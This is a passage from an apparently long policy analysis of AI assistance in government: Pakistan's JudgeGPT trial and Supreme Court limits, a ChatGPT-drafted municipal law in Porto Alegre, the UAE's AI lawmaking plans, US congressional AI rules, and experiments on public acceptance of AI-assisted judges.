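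On average, judges asked JudgeGPT to find the weaknesses in an argument in under 2 percent of their conversations, and asked for feedback on their own work in about 4 percent. These requests are the most likely to test a judge's view, and a future course could teach judges to make them.

### How to find out whether a judge made up her own mind

Nothing the researchers measured would distinguish a judge who worked through the whole file from one who signed a plausible draft. Both could issue the same opinion, with the same quality score and the same chance of an appeal. The judges reported spending about 16 hours a week on research and writing, and JudgeGPT did not noticeably change this. If they really closed a third more cases, the time per case fell from roughly 37 minutes to 27. This could be because the tool saved ten minutes of typing or because the judges read less.

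Researchers could test how closely judges check AI drafts by planting errors in them. They would give judges the drafts along with the files of closed cases, so that the errors couldn't affect a live one. Some drafts would state the opposite of what a precedent decided, as the CorMedix opinion did, or leave out an exhibit that changes the result. The researchers would then measure the share of errors the judges caught. Giving some judges one file for the afternoon and others twenty would show how much the checking depends on workload.

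A judge could catch every false citation and still adopt a draft's conclusion without thinking about it. To detect that, researchers could prepare two sound drafts for the same close case, one for each side, and give each judge one of them at random. Suppose 70 percent of judges rule for a tenant after reading the tenant's draft, and 40 percent do after reading the landlord's. The choice of draft would have shifted the result by 30 percentage points. The gap would be close to zero if every judge decided independently of the draft, and 100 points if every judge signed the draft she received. With 1,559 judges, the margin of error would be about five points.

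Some influence is healthy, because judges should be open to good arguments. It would be worrying if a faulty draft moved judges as much as a sound one. Jakesch and colleagues used a related method in their experiment with a slanted writing assistant, but their subjects were not judges, who may be harder to sway.

The researchers could use blind re-decision on rulings that judges had already made. A second judge would decide each case from the same file, without seeing the first ruling or any AI output. Unaided judges also disagree with each other, so the researchers would need to measure how often that happens. If two unaided judges disagree in 20 of 100 cases, but an unaided judge and an assisted one disagree in 30, the tool is probably changing results. The comparison would not show which judge was right.

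The easiest method is to record the judge's view before the AI answers. JudgeGPT already logs every prompt, so whenever a judge requests help with the outcome of a case, it could first ask for her provisional decision and the main reason for it. The log would then show how often she changed her mind after seeing the answer, which is close to what Raji and Liu call responsiveness. Writing down a view might make judges more independent, or it might only make them more stubborn. The researchers could find out by requiring this step for a randomly chosen half of the judges and testing both halves with planted errors.

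The Dane County trial cannot replace such tests, because it studied risk scores, and a draft is harder to set aside than a number. But judges who know they are in an experiment tend to be careful, so the tests would probably understate how much judges rely on AI in their ordinary work.

### The limits set by Pakistan's Supreme Court

In April 2025, as the last round of courses was ending, Pakistan's Supreme Court addressed judges' use of AI in *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed*. The case was a rent dispute in which a landlord had won his tenant's eviction on appeal in 2021 but lost in the Lahore High Court in 2022. Three years later, the Supreme Court gave the tenant two months to leave. Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah used the opinion to discuss delay in the courts and how AI might reduce it.

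He wrote that AI "is not, and must never become, a substitute for judicial decision-making", as quoted in The News' *AI mustn't undermine judicial decision-making*. He relied on two articles of the constitution, one guaranteeing a fair trial and the other promising cheap and speedy justice, according to Courting The Law's *Judicial Use of AI in Pakistan*. He accepted AI for legal research, clearer language and caseload management, but warned about bias, invented citations and systems whose output nobody can trace. Judges who use JudgeGPT must verify its references. *SC seeks AI use to enhance efficiency* (Malik, 2025) reported that the Court also recommended national guidelines with "clear boundaries".

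One use the Court welcomed is hard to reconcile with those limits. According to IPRI (2025), a policy institute in Pakistan, the Court saw potential for AI in organising large volumes of evidence and identifying the central legal questions in a long file. Choosing the central question often decides much of the case. In the grounded airline's case, a judge may well rule for the agency if she asks whether the fault was dangerous, but she will rule for the airline if she asks whether the agency inspected the right aircraft. A list of possible questions from the software would help her, provided she also looked for questions it had missed.

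The ban on substitution is hard to enforce, as in Colombia, because a finished ruling rarely shows whether the judge or the AI did the reasoning. A supervisor could use JudgeGPT's logs to see which judges had asked it what to decide. But Pakistan's trial judges depend on their superiors for promotion, and a judge who knew her superiors might read her prompts could become less independent of them. Mehmood and colleagues list punitive monitoring as a foreseeable misuse of their results. It would be safer to publish totals for each court and leave individual logs to the appeal courts.

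Shah had played a leading part in the judiciary's automation programme, and the researchers thank him for his guidance on developing JudgeGPT. His limits may still be sensible, but a court that is promoting a tool is not ideally placed to decide how much judges should trust it.

### Does delay destroy legitimacy?

At the end of 2024, Pakistan's courts had 2.26 million cases pending, 82 percent of them in the trial courts. Shah treated delay as a constitutional problem, and a later ruling, *Abdul Salam Khan v. Bank Al-Habib Ltd*, described efficient case management with AI tools as a constitutional responsibility, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2026). Delays like these suggest a serious argument for machine help, because people have little reason to respect a court that never reaches their case, however carefully it decides the others.

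Delay also favours whoever benefits from leaving things as they are. The landlord in *Ishfaq Ahmed* could not recover his years without the property, and a tenant who expects a long wait has less reason to settle. When a government order stays in force while a citizen challenges it, the government gets its way until the court rules. As with the American immigration appeals, people may not get a careful human judge if courts go without machine help.

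The argument proves that delay is harmful, but not that any quick decision is legitimate, since deciding cases by coin toss would also clear the backlog. A litigant who has waited four years is owed a judge's decision, and a judge who signs a draft without reading it ends her wait without giving her one. She may still prefer that to waiting another four years, and her preference deserves weight, especially if someone could review the result afterwards. But the trial provides no evidence of what litigants prefer, because the researchers surveyed only judges.

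The size of the backlog is also a poor measure of delay. The district courts had 1.86 million cases pending at the end of 2024, but they closed 4.96 million that year, so the backlog was about four and a half months of work at that pace. Many cases must move fairly quickly, while others, like the rent dispute, take years. The trial counted every closed case equally. The increase appeared larger in criminal cases than in civil ones, but the figures don't show whether long-delayed cases progressed. If JudgeGPT mainly helped judges close simple cases sooner, it did little to reduce the delays that make people give up on courts.

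Court delays are a good reason to use AI for tasks that leave the decision to the judge, but a much weaker reason to ask a model who should win. Pakistani judges have few staff, and a judge who has reasoned through a case loses nothing if software corrects her English or translates a document that she can check. If a court is tempted to ask a model for the outcome because it has too few judges, the honest alternative is to hire more or to change the law so that some disputes no longer need a judge.

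### What newer models might change

The Decoder argues that the trial's productivity gains are likely to be a minimum, because models newer than GPT-4 write better, make things up less often and handle complicated tasks more reliably. That is plausible for the time saved on drafting. JudgeGPT could take in only about 250 pages at once, including the retrieved passages and the recent conversation, so a tool that could reliably read a longer file would especially help with the slow cases.

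Better models could still make independent judgment harder to maintain. A judge who catches an invented precedent every week will keep checking the software's work, but if she finds only one mistake a year, she will probably check less. The mistakes that remain may be omissions or doubtful readings of the evidence, which are harder to spot than a fake case. She may also start asking the software to do more. The trial can't show which effect would be stronger, since all the judges with JudgeGPT used tools from the same family of models.

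Future researchers may also have less data on how judges use AI. JudgeGPT's monthly users fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, out of about 1,500 people with accounts. Some may have lost interest, and others may have moved to newer commercial chatbots, whose records the judiciary does not hold. A court that wants to know how its judges use AI therefore has to keep its own tool good enough that they choose it. It could then test whether judges catch fewer errors as the writing improves, by planting the same errors in drafts from an older and a newer model.

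## Laws drafted by AI: Porto Alegre, the United Arab Emirates and the US Congress

A judge who asks JudgeGPT who should win and signs its answer has not done her job. It is less clear that a legislator neglects hers by introducing a bill that ChatGPT wrote, because the bill has no force until her colleagues vote for it. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, voted on such a bill, and apparently only one of its 36 members knew that ChatGPT had written it.

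### A law about stolen water meters

In June of that year Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT 3.5 in a single sentence for a municipal bill, originating in the council and not the executive, to stop the water department from charging property owners to replace stolen water meters. ChatGPT produced the bill in about 15 seconds, according to Scottish Legal News' *Brazil*. It had eight articles and a statement of reasons, and Rosário's office filed it unchanged. To Vima's *The City That’s Trying to Replace Politicians With Computers* reports that he chose a boring subject because he expected the bill to pass easily.

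The records of Porto Alegre's city council, the Câmara Municipal, include both ChatGPT's articles and the version that the council's drafting office made from them. The drafters turned the text into an amendment to a 1987 law, merged several articles and deleted one. They also replaced "property owner" with "user of the service". This change probably matters more than it seems, because ChatGPT's wording did not clearly protect a tenant who pays the water bill. News reports that AI wrote the whole law are therefore slightly exaggerated.

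But most of the policy came from ChatGPT. Rosário had asked only for a ban on the charge. ChatGPT added a 30-day deadline for installing the new meter, free water if the department misses the deadline, and an exception for users who negligently failed to protect the old meter. All three are in the enacted law, Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar nº 993* (2023). Read literally, the law lets the department bill a household whose meter arrives on day 30, while a household that waits until day 31 owes nothing for the whole unmeasured period. Rosário liked the idea of free water. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) quotes him as saying, "I kept it, even though it wasn't mine."

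The council approved the bill unanimously in October, the Associated Press reported, and it took effect on 23 November. Rosário revealed its origin only after the mayor had signed it. He told the agency that the bill "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote" if he had revealed this earlier. The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, conceded that no rule forbade what Rosário had done but called it a "dangerous precedent" because more complex laws might follow. Rosário responded to such worries by saying that councillors often copy another city's law and that ChatGPT does much the same with laws on the internet.

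### Was anything wrong with the vote?

The bill fits on one page, so every councillor could have read it, and its words mean the same whoever wrote them. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that members of a large assembly seldom share any intention beyond the text they voted for. On that view, Rosário's colleagues were entitled only to a text and a vote on it, and they got both.

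This would settle the matter if councillors examined every bill for themselves, but they have too many bills, so they divide the work. On a dull bill about water meters, most of them assume the sponsor has thought about the details and somebody else has checked the law. Rosário didn't notice that ChatGPT's statement of reasons broke off mid-sentence until the drafting office told him, which suggests he had not read it to the end.

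The official reviews did not address the bill's details either, such as whether the department could replace a meter in 30 days or what free water might cost. The council's attorney, in Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Parecer Prévio nº 713/23* (2023), found the bill lawful and left its merits to the members, who alone may judge them. The constitution and justice committee voted seven to none to approve a report that dealt only with legality. Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Parecer CCJ* (2023) lists Rosário, the committee's vice-president, among the seven.

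The attorney did raise one point that should have prompted discussion. He wrote that courts normally hold the user responsible for a stolen meter, because the user has a duty to look after it, though a law could shift that responsibility to the city. Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Exposição de Motivos* (2023), the bill's official statement of reasons, follows ChatGPT's text almost word for word. It calls the charge potentially unfair because the water department is responsible for the meter's security. The bill was meant to change who was responsible, but this reason assumed that the department already was. A councillor could easily have defended the change on better grounds, such as that a household can do little to stop a thief, but the official reasons include no such argument.

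The harm was small, and the law may well be a good one, but Rosário was wrong to let his colleagues rely on work he had not done. He thought they would have rejected the bill out of prejudice, and he may have been right, but the choice was theirs. If he had told them that ChatGPT wrote the draft and that the department had confirmed the deadline was realistic, they would have had a better basis for their vote than they have for many bills written by people.

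### What legislative judgment consists of

A judge decides a case alone or on a small panel, whereas a legislature spreads its judgment of a bill over many people and several stages. A bill can win a vote after skipping most of those stages.

Someone first has to decide that stolen water meters deserve the council's time when bus fares and flooded streets need attention too. Members hear from the households, landlords and water department the law would affect, and from the other customers, who will pay for the new meters through their bills. Members then bargain. The department might accept the cost of new meters if careless users still have to pay, and a member from a poor district might agree to that exception if the council defines carelessness narrowly. Members also debate the bill, which sometimes changes a mind and more often exposes a weak clause. Finally they vote in public, and voters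 can punish them for it at the next election.

Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgment as well as his industry. Voters could remove him if they distrusted that judgment, and six years later he gave up the seat because he was about to lose it. Software that cast a member's vote would break this arrangement, because voters cannot remove a model they have come to distrust.

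The earlier stages are easier to skip without anyone noticing, because a statute looks the same whether or not they took place. In the first stage, a member who asks a model which problems in her city need a law lets it set part of her agenda. If she asks it what landlords would object to, she may get a sensible list, but she hasn't heard from any landlords or promised them anything. A model can also propose a compromise between the department and the households, which could help if they are stuck, as long as the two sides themselves accept it.

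Independent judgment can't require each legislator to form her own view of every clause. Members follow their party or a colleague who knows the subject, and on most bills this is reasonable. Real legislatures could meet this standard: for each important choice in a bill, at least one elected member has made it deliberately and can defend it, and the others have had a fair chance to object. Porto Alegre's law meets the standard for the ban on the charge and probably for the free water, but it is doubtful that it does for the 30 days and the negligence exception.

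### Drafting offices, model bills and unread bills

Legislators rarely wrote their own bills before ChatGPT, so it should be compared with the people who wrote bills for them. Many legislatures have a drafting office like Porto Alegre's, whose lawyers turn a member's idea into legal text. Before writing much, a good drafter asks the member questions, such as whether the ban covers tenants, how long the department has, and what happens if the user left the gate open. The member has to answer, and his answers set the policy. ChatGPT filled the same gaps in Rosário's sentence without asking. He could have told it to list the open questions first, and a legislature could make that the default setting of any drafting tool it buys.

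Defenders of traditional lawmaking have a harder case when AI drafting is compared with a lobby's model bill. A trade association gives a legislator a finished text, and any definition that favors the association is there on purpose. A chatbot has no client in that sense. But journalists and opponents can sometimes trace a model bill to the association, work out what it wanted and argue about that. Nobody can trace ChatGPT's negligence exception to a particular interest. It may have come from a Brazilian statute, an insurance policy or a chance continuation of the previous sentence.

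This also weakens Rosário's comparison with copying another city's law. A councillor who copies a law from Curitiba can ask officials there whether the deadline worked, but ChatGPT's text had no track record that anyone could look up.

Members also vote for bills they have not read, whoever wrote them. In June 2025 Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had not known that the budget bill she voted for would bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and that she would have voted no. The House had passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. The moratorium was later removed after opposition from both parties, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI is being implemented in government. How does that work legislatively?* AI software could have pointed her to the two-page section, which she could have read in five minutes. This use of AI adds to a legislator's judgment. It would be much riskier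 for her to trust a chatbot that told her a thousand-page bill contained nothing she would object to, because she could confirm that only by reading the whole bill.

### Who gains from AI drafting

Legislators with the least staff support have the most to gain from AI drafting. Amber Hulse, a Republican in South Dakota's state senate, has no full-time staff and uses AI for almost everything, including writing legislation, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Legislatures with the fewest resources also copy the most from lobbyists, so a cheap drafting tool might make members like her less dependent on them.

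AI drafting could also make legislators less dependent on the executive. In Britain, government lawyers draft nearly every bill that becomes law, and a backbencher who dislikes a clause may struggle to write a workable alternative. A legislature that can write its own detailed text is a stronger check on the executive than one that can only accept or reject what a ministry sends. Rosário's prompt specified that the bill should come from the council and not the executive.

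Legislators can draft with AI more carefully than they did in Porto Alegre. In 2023 the Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold used ChatGPT to help write a bill regulating generative AI, and said it got his team 70 percent of the way. His staff had to do the rest, which gave them a reason to review ChatGPT's draft.

The subject of Finegold's bill raises a conflict of interest, however. If a company's product drafts the law that governs the company, the draft may define the regulated systems slightly too narrowly without anyone intending it. Finegold's bill is no evidence that this happened, but the models that Patel and colleagues tested leaned towards corporations. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, a slanted assistant also shifted its users' own opinions, so a sponsor could come to share a draft's slant and would then be unlikely to notice it.

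Rosário's 30 days illustrate a more ordinary loss of control. The number was in the first draft, nobody had a strong reason to change it, and it became law. Defaults in forms and contracts often survive in the same way. If a hundred councils ask the same model for a bill about water meters, they may all adopt similar defaults, and the country would lose the chance to compare a city that tried ten days with one that tried sixty. Councils that copy each other also end up with similar laws, but they usually copy something that at least one city has tried.

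The lack of bargaining may make the law harder for courts to interpret later. Under the new law, the department can charge a user who failed to take "adequate security measures", a phrase the law does not define. Suppose the department refuses a free meter to a woman whose front gate has no lock. If the department had demanded the exception in return for supporting the bill, a committee report or a speech might show what both sides had in mind, and a judge could use it. But there was no such deal, and the council's drafters had also deleted ChatGPT's article allowing the department to issue detailed rules, so the judge would have to guess what the phrase means.

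Faster drafting also gives everyone else in the chamber more to read. A member who can produce twenty amendments in an afternoon with AI has no more time than before to read the amendments her colleagues produce. AI can thus cause something like oversight lag inside the legislature itself.

### The Emirates' Regulatory Intelligence Office

On 14 April 2025 the United Arab Emirates Cabinet approved an AI system to speed up lawmaking across the whole government. A new Regulatory Intelligence Office within the Cabinet's General Secretariat would run it. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet* announced that the system would accelerate the legislative process "by up to 70 percent" by cutting the time needed for research, drafting, evaluation and enactment.

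The plan goes well beyond drafting. According to Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025), the government would build a database linking laws to court judgments and public services so that it could follow how each law affects society, and AI would suggest changes. If the Emirates shortened the time a landlord has to return a deposit, the system might show officials within months whether disputes over deposits had fallen, which most legislatures find out late, if at all.

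Since then, the government has mostly published plans and principles. In May 2025 the Cabinet's secretariat introduced the system to more than 120 federal and local leaders, according to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025). A government white paper, summarised by the law firm Pinsent Masons, ranks "legislative coherence and clarity" above "faster law" and promises human oversight and transparency. This is a more careful aim than the original announcement suggested. In June 2026 the government created a federal authority for AI and data that reports to the Cabinet. The authority takes over three existing bodies, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), but not the Regulatory Intelligence Office.

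The 70 percent figure is still a promise. It is also a maximum ("up to"), so a government could reach it on one simple amendment while its major laws took as long as before. To judge the result, an outsider would need to know how long comparable laws took before 2025 and how often the government had to correct the new ones.

A faster process run by the executive also doesn't check the executive. In the Emirates, the Cabinet prepares federal laws and the Federal National Council reviews them. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of the council's 40 members. The council can propose amendments, but the president and the rulers can enact a law over its objections, and better drafting doesn't change that. The council may also have less time to find a bill's faults, because the promised saving covers evaluation and enactment as well as drafting. If a law now takes a year from first research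 to enactment, a 70 percent cut would leave less than four months for everything, including the council's review.

Executives write most laws in many democracies too, so the UAE differs mainly in how little power its council has. A British government can lose the vote even on a well-drafted bill. A legislature with that power could insist on keeping its own timetable when ministries speed up theirs, and could even claim some of the months saved for hearings. The Emirati council has no comparable power.

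The database might be more useful to overseers than the drafting tool. If members of the council, judges and journalists could see which laws were failing, they could use the Cabinet's own figures to question it. But the office that holds the data is part of the Cabinet's secretariat, which can decide what to release. The white paper also describes officials responding to some findings with "targeted guidance" or "local adjustments", and officials can usually issue guidance without a new law that others could review.

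### What the US Congress allows

Members of the US Congress and their staff have adopted AI office by office, with no plan comparable to the Emirates'. This summer Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that made no sense. It included a time stamp and the words "Claude responded", because an aide had pasted in a chatbot's reply. Luna saw nothing wrong with the aide using a chatbot, and The Washington Post confirmed that he had broken no House rule.

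The House adopted its first chamber-wide AI policy in August 2024. Officials would not publish all of it, but gave scheduling, translation and transcription as examples of permitted uses, according to FedScoop's *House announces new AI policy establishing guardrails, approval process*. A year later the House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, about half of which are now in use. Staff may also use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Current guidance forbids them to enter constituents' personal information, create deepfakes, make personnel decisions with AI or let it finalise legislation. A supervisor must approve some uses, such as letters to constituents and talking points, according to Newsmax's *Senate Green Lights ChatGPT, Copilot for Staff* (2026), which cites the New York Times.

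Enforcement seems almost non-existent. Staff who break the rules could in theory lose their jobs or even go to prison, but nobody The Washington Post asked knew of either chamber disciplining anyone. Most of the staff it interviewed did not know the rules. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan has gone further in her office, where staff must take training, may not use AI to produce final products such as speeches, and face unannounced spot checks.

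The House rule on finalising legislation is the most relevant to the problem in Porto Alegre, but it would not have prevented it. The rule requires a person to work on the text last, and the council's drafters did that. They corrected the form and kept a deadline that no one had asked for. A rule about substance would require the sponsor to identify each deadline, exception and penalty that the AI added to his instructions and explain why he kept it. This would have taken a few lines for Rosário's bill. It would be a burden for a long bill, but a sponsor who is unwilling to do it probably shouldn't file the bill.

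The Senate is stricter about which tools its staff may use. In March 2026 its sergeant-at-arms, who runs the chamber's computers, approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT. The memo, which 404 Media published in *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*, describes Copilot as helping with "routine Senate work" such as summaries, briefing material and research. Six months later, staff still had no approved agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026). The approved chatbots are not allowed to search the Senate's shared folders or email by themselves. Even so, Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio has said his office has an AI staffer called Albert that does research. His office did not tell NPR what powers Albert or whether it complies with the rules.

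### Oversight or correspondence?

People familiar with the House's operations told The Washington Post that it adopted AI so quickly partly to keep pace with the executive branch. One said that otherwise "we're not performing effective oversight". Congress appears to accept this oversight-lag argument, but the uses of the tools that members and aides describe are less impressive.

Most of the uses they describe are for publicity, letters and quick facts. One press secretary asked Claude for the names of local reporters before a town hall, and AI saves her three or four hours a week overall. Another aide has built a database of every journalist he has pitched. Staff use AI to sort mail and write speeches and press releases, and Senator Elizabeth Warren uses it to look up demographic figures. These examples come from interviews, not usage logs, so the share of the work they represent is unknown,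 and an aide investigating an agency would have good reason not to describe his methods to a reporter. Still, the House's tools have mainly made it easier for members to communicate, which the executive has little reason to fear.

A few uses do bear on oversight. A Republican aide drafts amendments to spending bills with Copilot, and Congress's control of money is its strongest power over agencies. The subcommittee he works for has used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. This saves time, but the choice of witnesses determines which interests a committee hears. A model asked for experts will probably list those who appear most often in print. A mechanic who saw an agency inspector skip a plane is unlikely to be among them. Committees have traditionally learned of such people from staff who spend their days on the phone.

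Colin Raby, one of the first AI specialists to work in Congress, has given a better example. He used AI to compare a pesticide's label with a state's research and found that the two conflicted. When he contacted the state, it admitted a mistake in its research that it had not known about. Raby pointed out that such conflicts are hard to find in long guidance books and reports. Once software has found one, however, a person can compare the two passages and ask the responsible officials about it. The example is small and concerned a state rather than a federal agency, but the method would also work on larger agency records.

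The Senate's restrictions make that harder. Because the approved chatbots can't search the chamber's files, an aide who receives a large set of agency documents has to choose which ones to give the software, which can't find a contradiction in a document the aide left out. The Senate has a serious reason for caution, since an agent with access to a committee's files could leak a whistleblower's name. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, a think tank, accepts that the risk is real but told NPR that it isn't the best reason for withholding approval. He thinks the sergeant-at-arms has an incentive to refuse because the sergeant-at-arms expects to be blamed if something goes wrong. Senate leaders could change that by asking for a secure search tool for investigations and taking responsibility for the decision.

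They would also have to consider who supplies it. The Transportation Department planned to write rules with Gemini, and Senate staff may now use Gemini to read them. A committee could run the same documents through two companies' models and have an aide follow up wherever the models disagree. This wouldn't catch an error both models made, but it would make the committee less dependent on the tool the department used.

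One Democratic staffer wants to give a model his boss's past statements so that it can write in the lawmaker's voice. This is harmless for a birthday greeting, but if the model wrote a question to a cabinet secretary, it would produce what the member would have asked last year, and an official who had read the same statements could have the answer ready.

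## Experiments on whether the public accepts AI-assisted judges and legislators

Ramiro Rosário hid ChatGPT's part in his bill because he expected his colleagues to vote against it if they knew. Researchers have tested whether the public is equally wary of AI, mostly with stories about judges. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated decisions by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Participants considered the algorithm less fair than the human, but the difference disappeared when a human reviewed its recommendation, even if the review was minimal.

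Someone who rejects an AI judge may therefore accept a human judge who uses AI. The evidence is more mixed on whether people still trust a judge after she discloses that she used AI in their own case.

### An algorithm that decides alone

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) compared human and AI judges in an experiment with 1,710 Americans, run in September 2020. The sample matched the population by age, gender, race and politics. Each participant read one short story in which a 25-year-old called John Smith lost his case. Either an arbitrator refused him a refund for a $2,500 camera, a court denied him bail on a drugs charge, or a court gave him the maximum sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller had a fatal heart attack during his robbery. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether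 he could work out how much each factor had counted in the decision. They described the human and the algorithm as equally competent.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair on average than a human judge's. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 and an understandable decision raised it by 0.31. A second study gave 5,086 people only the bail story and found a gap of 0.58. In that study, a hearing and an understandable decision each raised the rating by about 0.29.

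For the algorithm, a "hearing" meant that John spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. This improved the algorithm's rating about as much as an ordinary hearing improved the judge's. In the second study, the two improvements together were worth about as much as the gap between the human and the algorithm, so an algorithm that offered both would score roughly the same as a human who offered neither. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call this possibility "algorithmic offsetting". A human who offered both would still score higher, so offsetting is most relevant where people now get a poor human procedure, such as the unexplained orders of the Board of Immigration Appeals.

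The kind of case mattered more than who decided it. According to the published estimates, participants rated the procedure about 4.4 when an algorithm gave John the maximum sentence for bank robbery, but about 3.6 when a human arbitrator refused him a refund from an online shop. They may dislike arbitration with online shops, or they may have thought the bank robber deserved his sentence. Their ratings of the procedure were probably also affected by what they thought of the case.

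An exploratory analysis suggests that the algorithm did worse partly because participants thought it less accurate and less thorough. These beliefs explained more of the gap than doubts about whether it understood John or let him have his say. Many people may therefore agree with Volokh and Huq that the quality of decisions is what counts, and disagree only about how good the machine is. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia expect that accuracy figures could eventually persuade such people. But participants had already read in the story that the algorithm was highly accurate, and they apparently didn't quite believe it.

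The understandable decision in these stories followed a flowchart that anybody could retrace. A language model can't offer that, but it can write reasons, which may reassure people just as well. *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) studied decisions by public authorities, such as university admissions. It found that reasons tailored to the individual improved the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, and largely closed the gap between them. This improvement is desirable only if the stated reasons are the real ones, and nothing suggests that the person reading them could tell whether they are.

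*Ruled by robots* (2024) found that more than 60 percent of participants chose an algorithm over a person to decide how to redistribute money, but then rated people's decisions more favourably than the algorithm's. Their ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and their ideas of a fair division. A court could therefore get opposite answers from the same public if it asked which kind of judge people want and how they rate actual rulings.

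### A judge who consults an algorithm

Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, asked 1,800 Americans (equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and white participants) about a judge who set bail or sentenced a defendant. The judge relied on expertise alone, an AI tool alone, or both. Participants also picked words such as "honesty" or "biased" to describe what they read, and the researchers subtracted the number of negative words from the number of positive ones.

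| Average score | Expertise only | Expertise and AI | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Procedural justice (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Positive minus negative words | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

The judge's legitimacy score was 0.08 points lower, about a fifth of a standard deviation, when the judge consulted the tool. The effect is small, but the measure may understate it, because most of the items in the first two rows are about judges in general, for example "Judges are fair and impartial", and one short story will hardly change anyone's mind about all judges. The words described the story itself, and their score fell by over a fifth when the judge consulted AI and by four-fifths when the judge relied on it completely.

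The newer studies found no such drop in ratings. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) showed 264 people a legal decision and varied its stated source. Participants rated a decision made by a human and an AI together much like one made by a human, but rated a decision made by an AI alone as less fair. If the groups were equal in size, each had fewer than a hundred people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference as small as the one Fine and colleagues found. The 2026 study by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues was much larger, so its result is more likely due to the wording, which made it clearer than the story in the earlier study that the human kept the final say. Using AI as an adviser seems to lower the public's opinion of a judge little or not at all, and far less than letting AI decide.

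More troublingly, people hardly care how much the judge checks. ACLE (2025), a law and economics centre in Amsterdam, summarised an earlier version of the same research, with more than 4,800 observations. Some participants read about a judge who reviewed the case thoroughly, and others about one who reviewed it briefly. Even the brief review closed the gap completely. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes people accept a flawed algorithm. Ben Green had argued that human oversight can legitimise bad tools, and these experiments suggest that it can do so with the public too.

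In the 2026 results, human review closed the gap completely for white and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. The earlier version had found a smaller gap among Black participants to begin with. One possible explanation for both results is that people with reason to distrust human judges lose less when a machine replaces one and gain less when a judge reviews its work. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, cites a 2024 study by Kim and Peng in which racial and ethnic minorities also approved of AI judging more than the majority did.

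Fine and colleagues interpreted their data as showing a similar openness, but that interpretation is less well supported, because their Black participants gave higher legitimacy scores overall (3.30, against 3.21 for white and 3.19 for Hispanic participants) and the effect of AI on those scores did not differ significantly by race.

People's views also depend on the stage at which a judge uses the software. *Algorithms in the court* reports an exploratory survey that asked separately about gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. Respondents generally thought algorithms were fairest at gathering information, which is understandable because a search seems harmless compared with sentencing someone. But this is also the stage where the parties are least likely to notice the AI's mistakes, as in the imagined version of Emilio's case.

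### Members of parliament

There is much less research on legislators. Nobody appears to have run a randomised experiment on how voters react to a law that a legislator drafted with AI, so the best evidence comes from ordinary surveys. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, asked 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan about AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions, and about AI or robots that decide in their place. Respondents in both countries were cautious, but they supported help more than replacement. British respondents opposed replacement especially strongly.

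The first question is worded in favor of AI, because respondents are told that the decisions get better. Neither question describes what happened in Porto Alegre, where humans cast every vote and ChatGPT wrote most of the policy. A respondent could welcome AI that helps her representative understand a budget and still be appalled that ChatGPT invented a deadline.

The survey also found more support among people who trusted the government and people who felt able to use AI, while women and older people were more sceptical. The finding on trust complicates the oversight-lag argument, because the citizens who most want parliament to restrain the executive are presumably those who distrust the government, and they may be the least willing to let parliament use AI to do it.

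### Does it pay to disclose?

Most readers of a ruling still assume that a person wrote it, so they will usually presume that a judge who doesn't mention AI worked without it. Comparing an assisted judge with an unaided one therefore gives a rough estimate of how much public acceptance a judge would lose by disclosing that she used AI, somewhere between none and the small drop in the table.

Research in other fields suggests that disclosing AI use does more harm. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI consistently lost trust, mainly because participants considered them less legitimate. The loss was smaller among participants who thought well of AI. The paper also describes a study by Rae in which readers trusted the quality of a text just as much when they believed AI had contributed, but considered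 its author less qualified and less hard-working. That might be a particular problem for judges, because part of their authority comes from the belief that they did the work.

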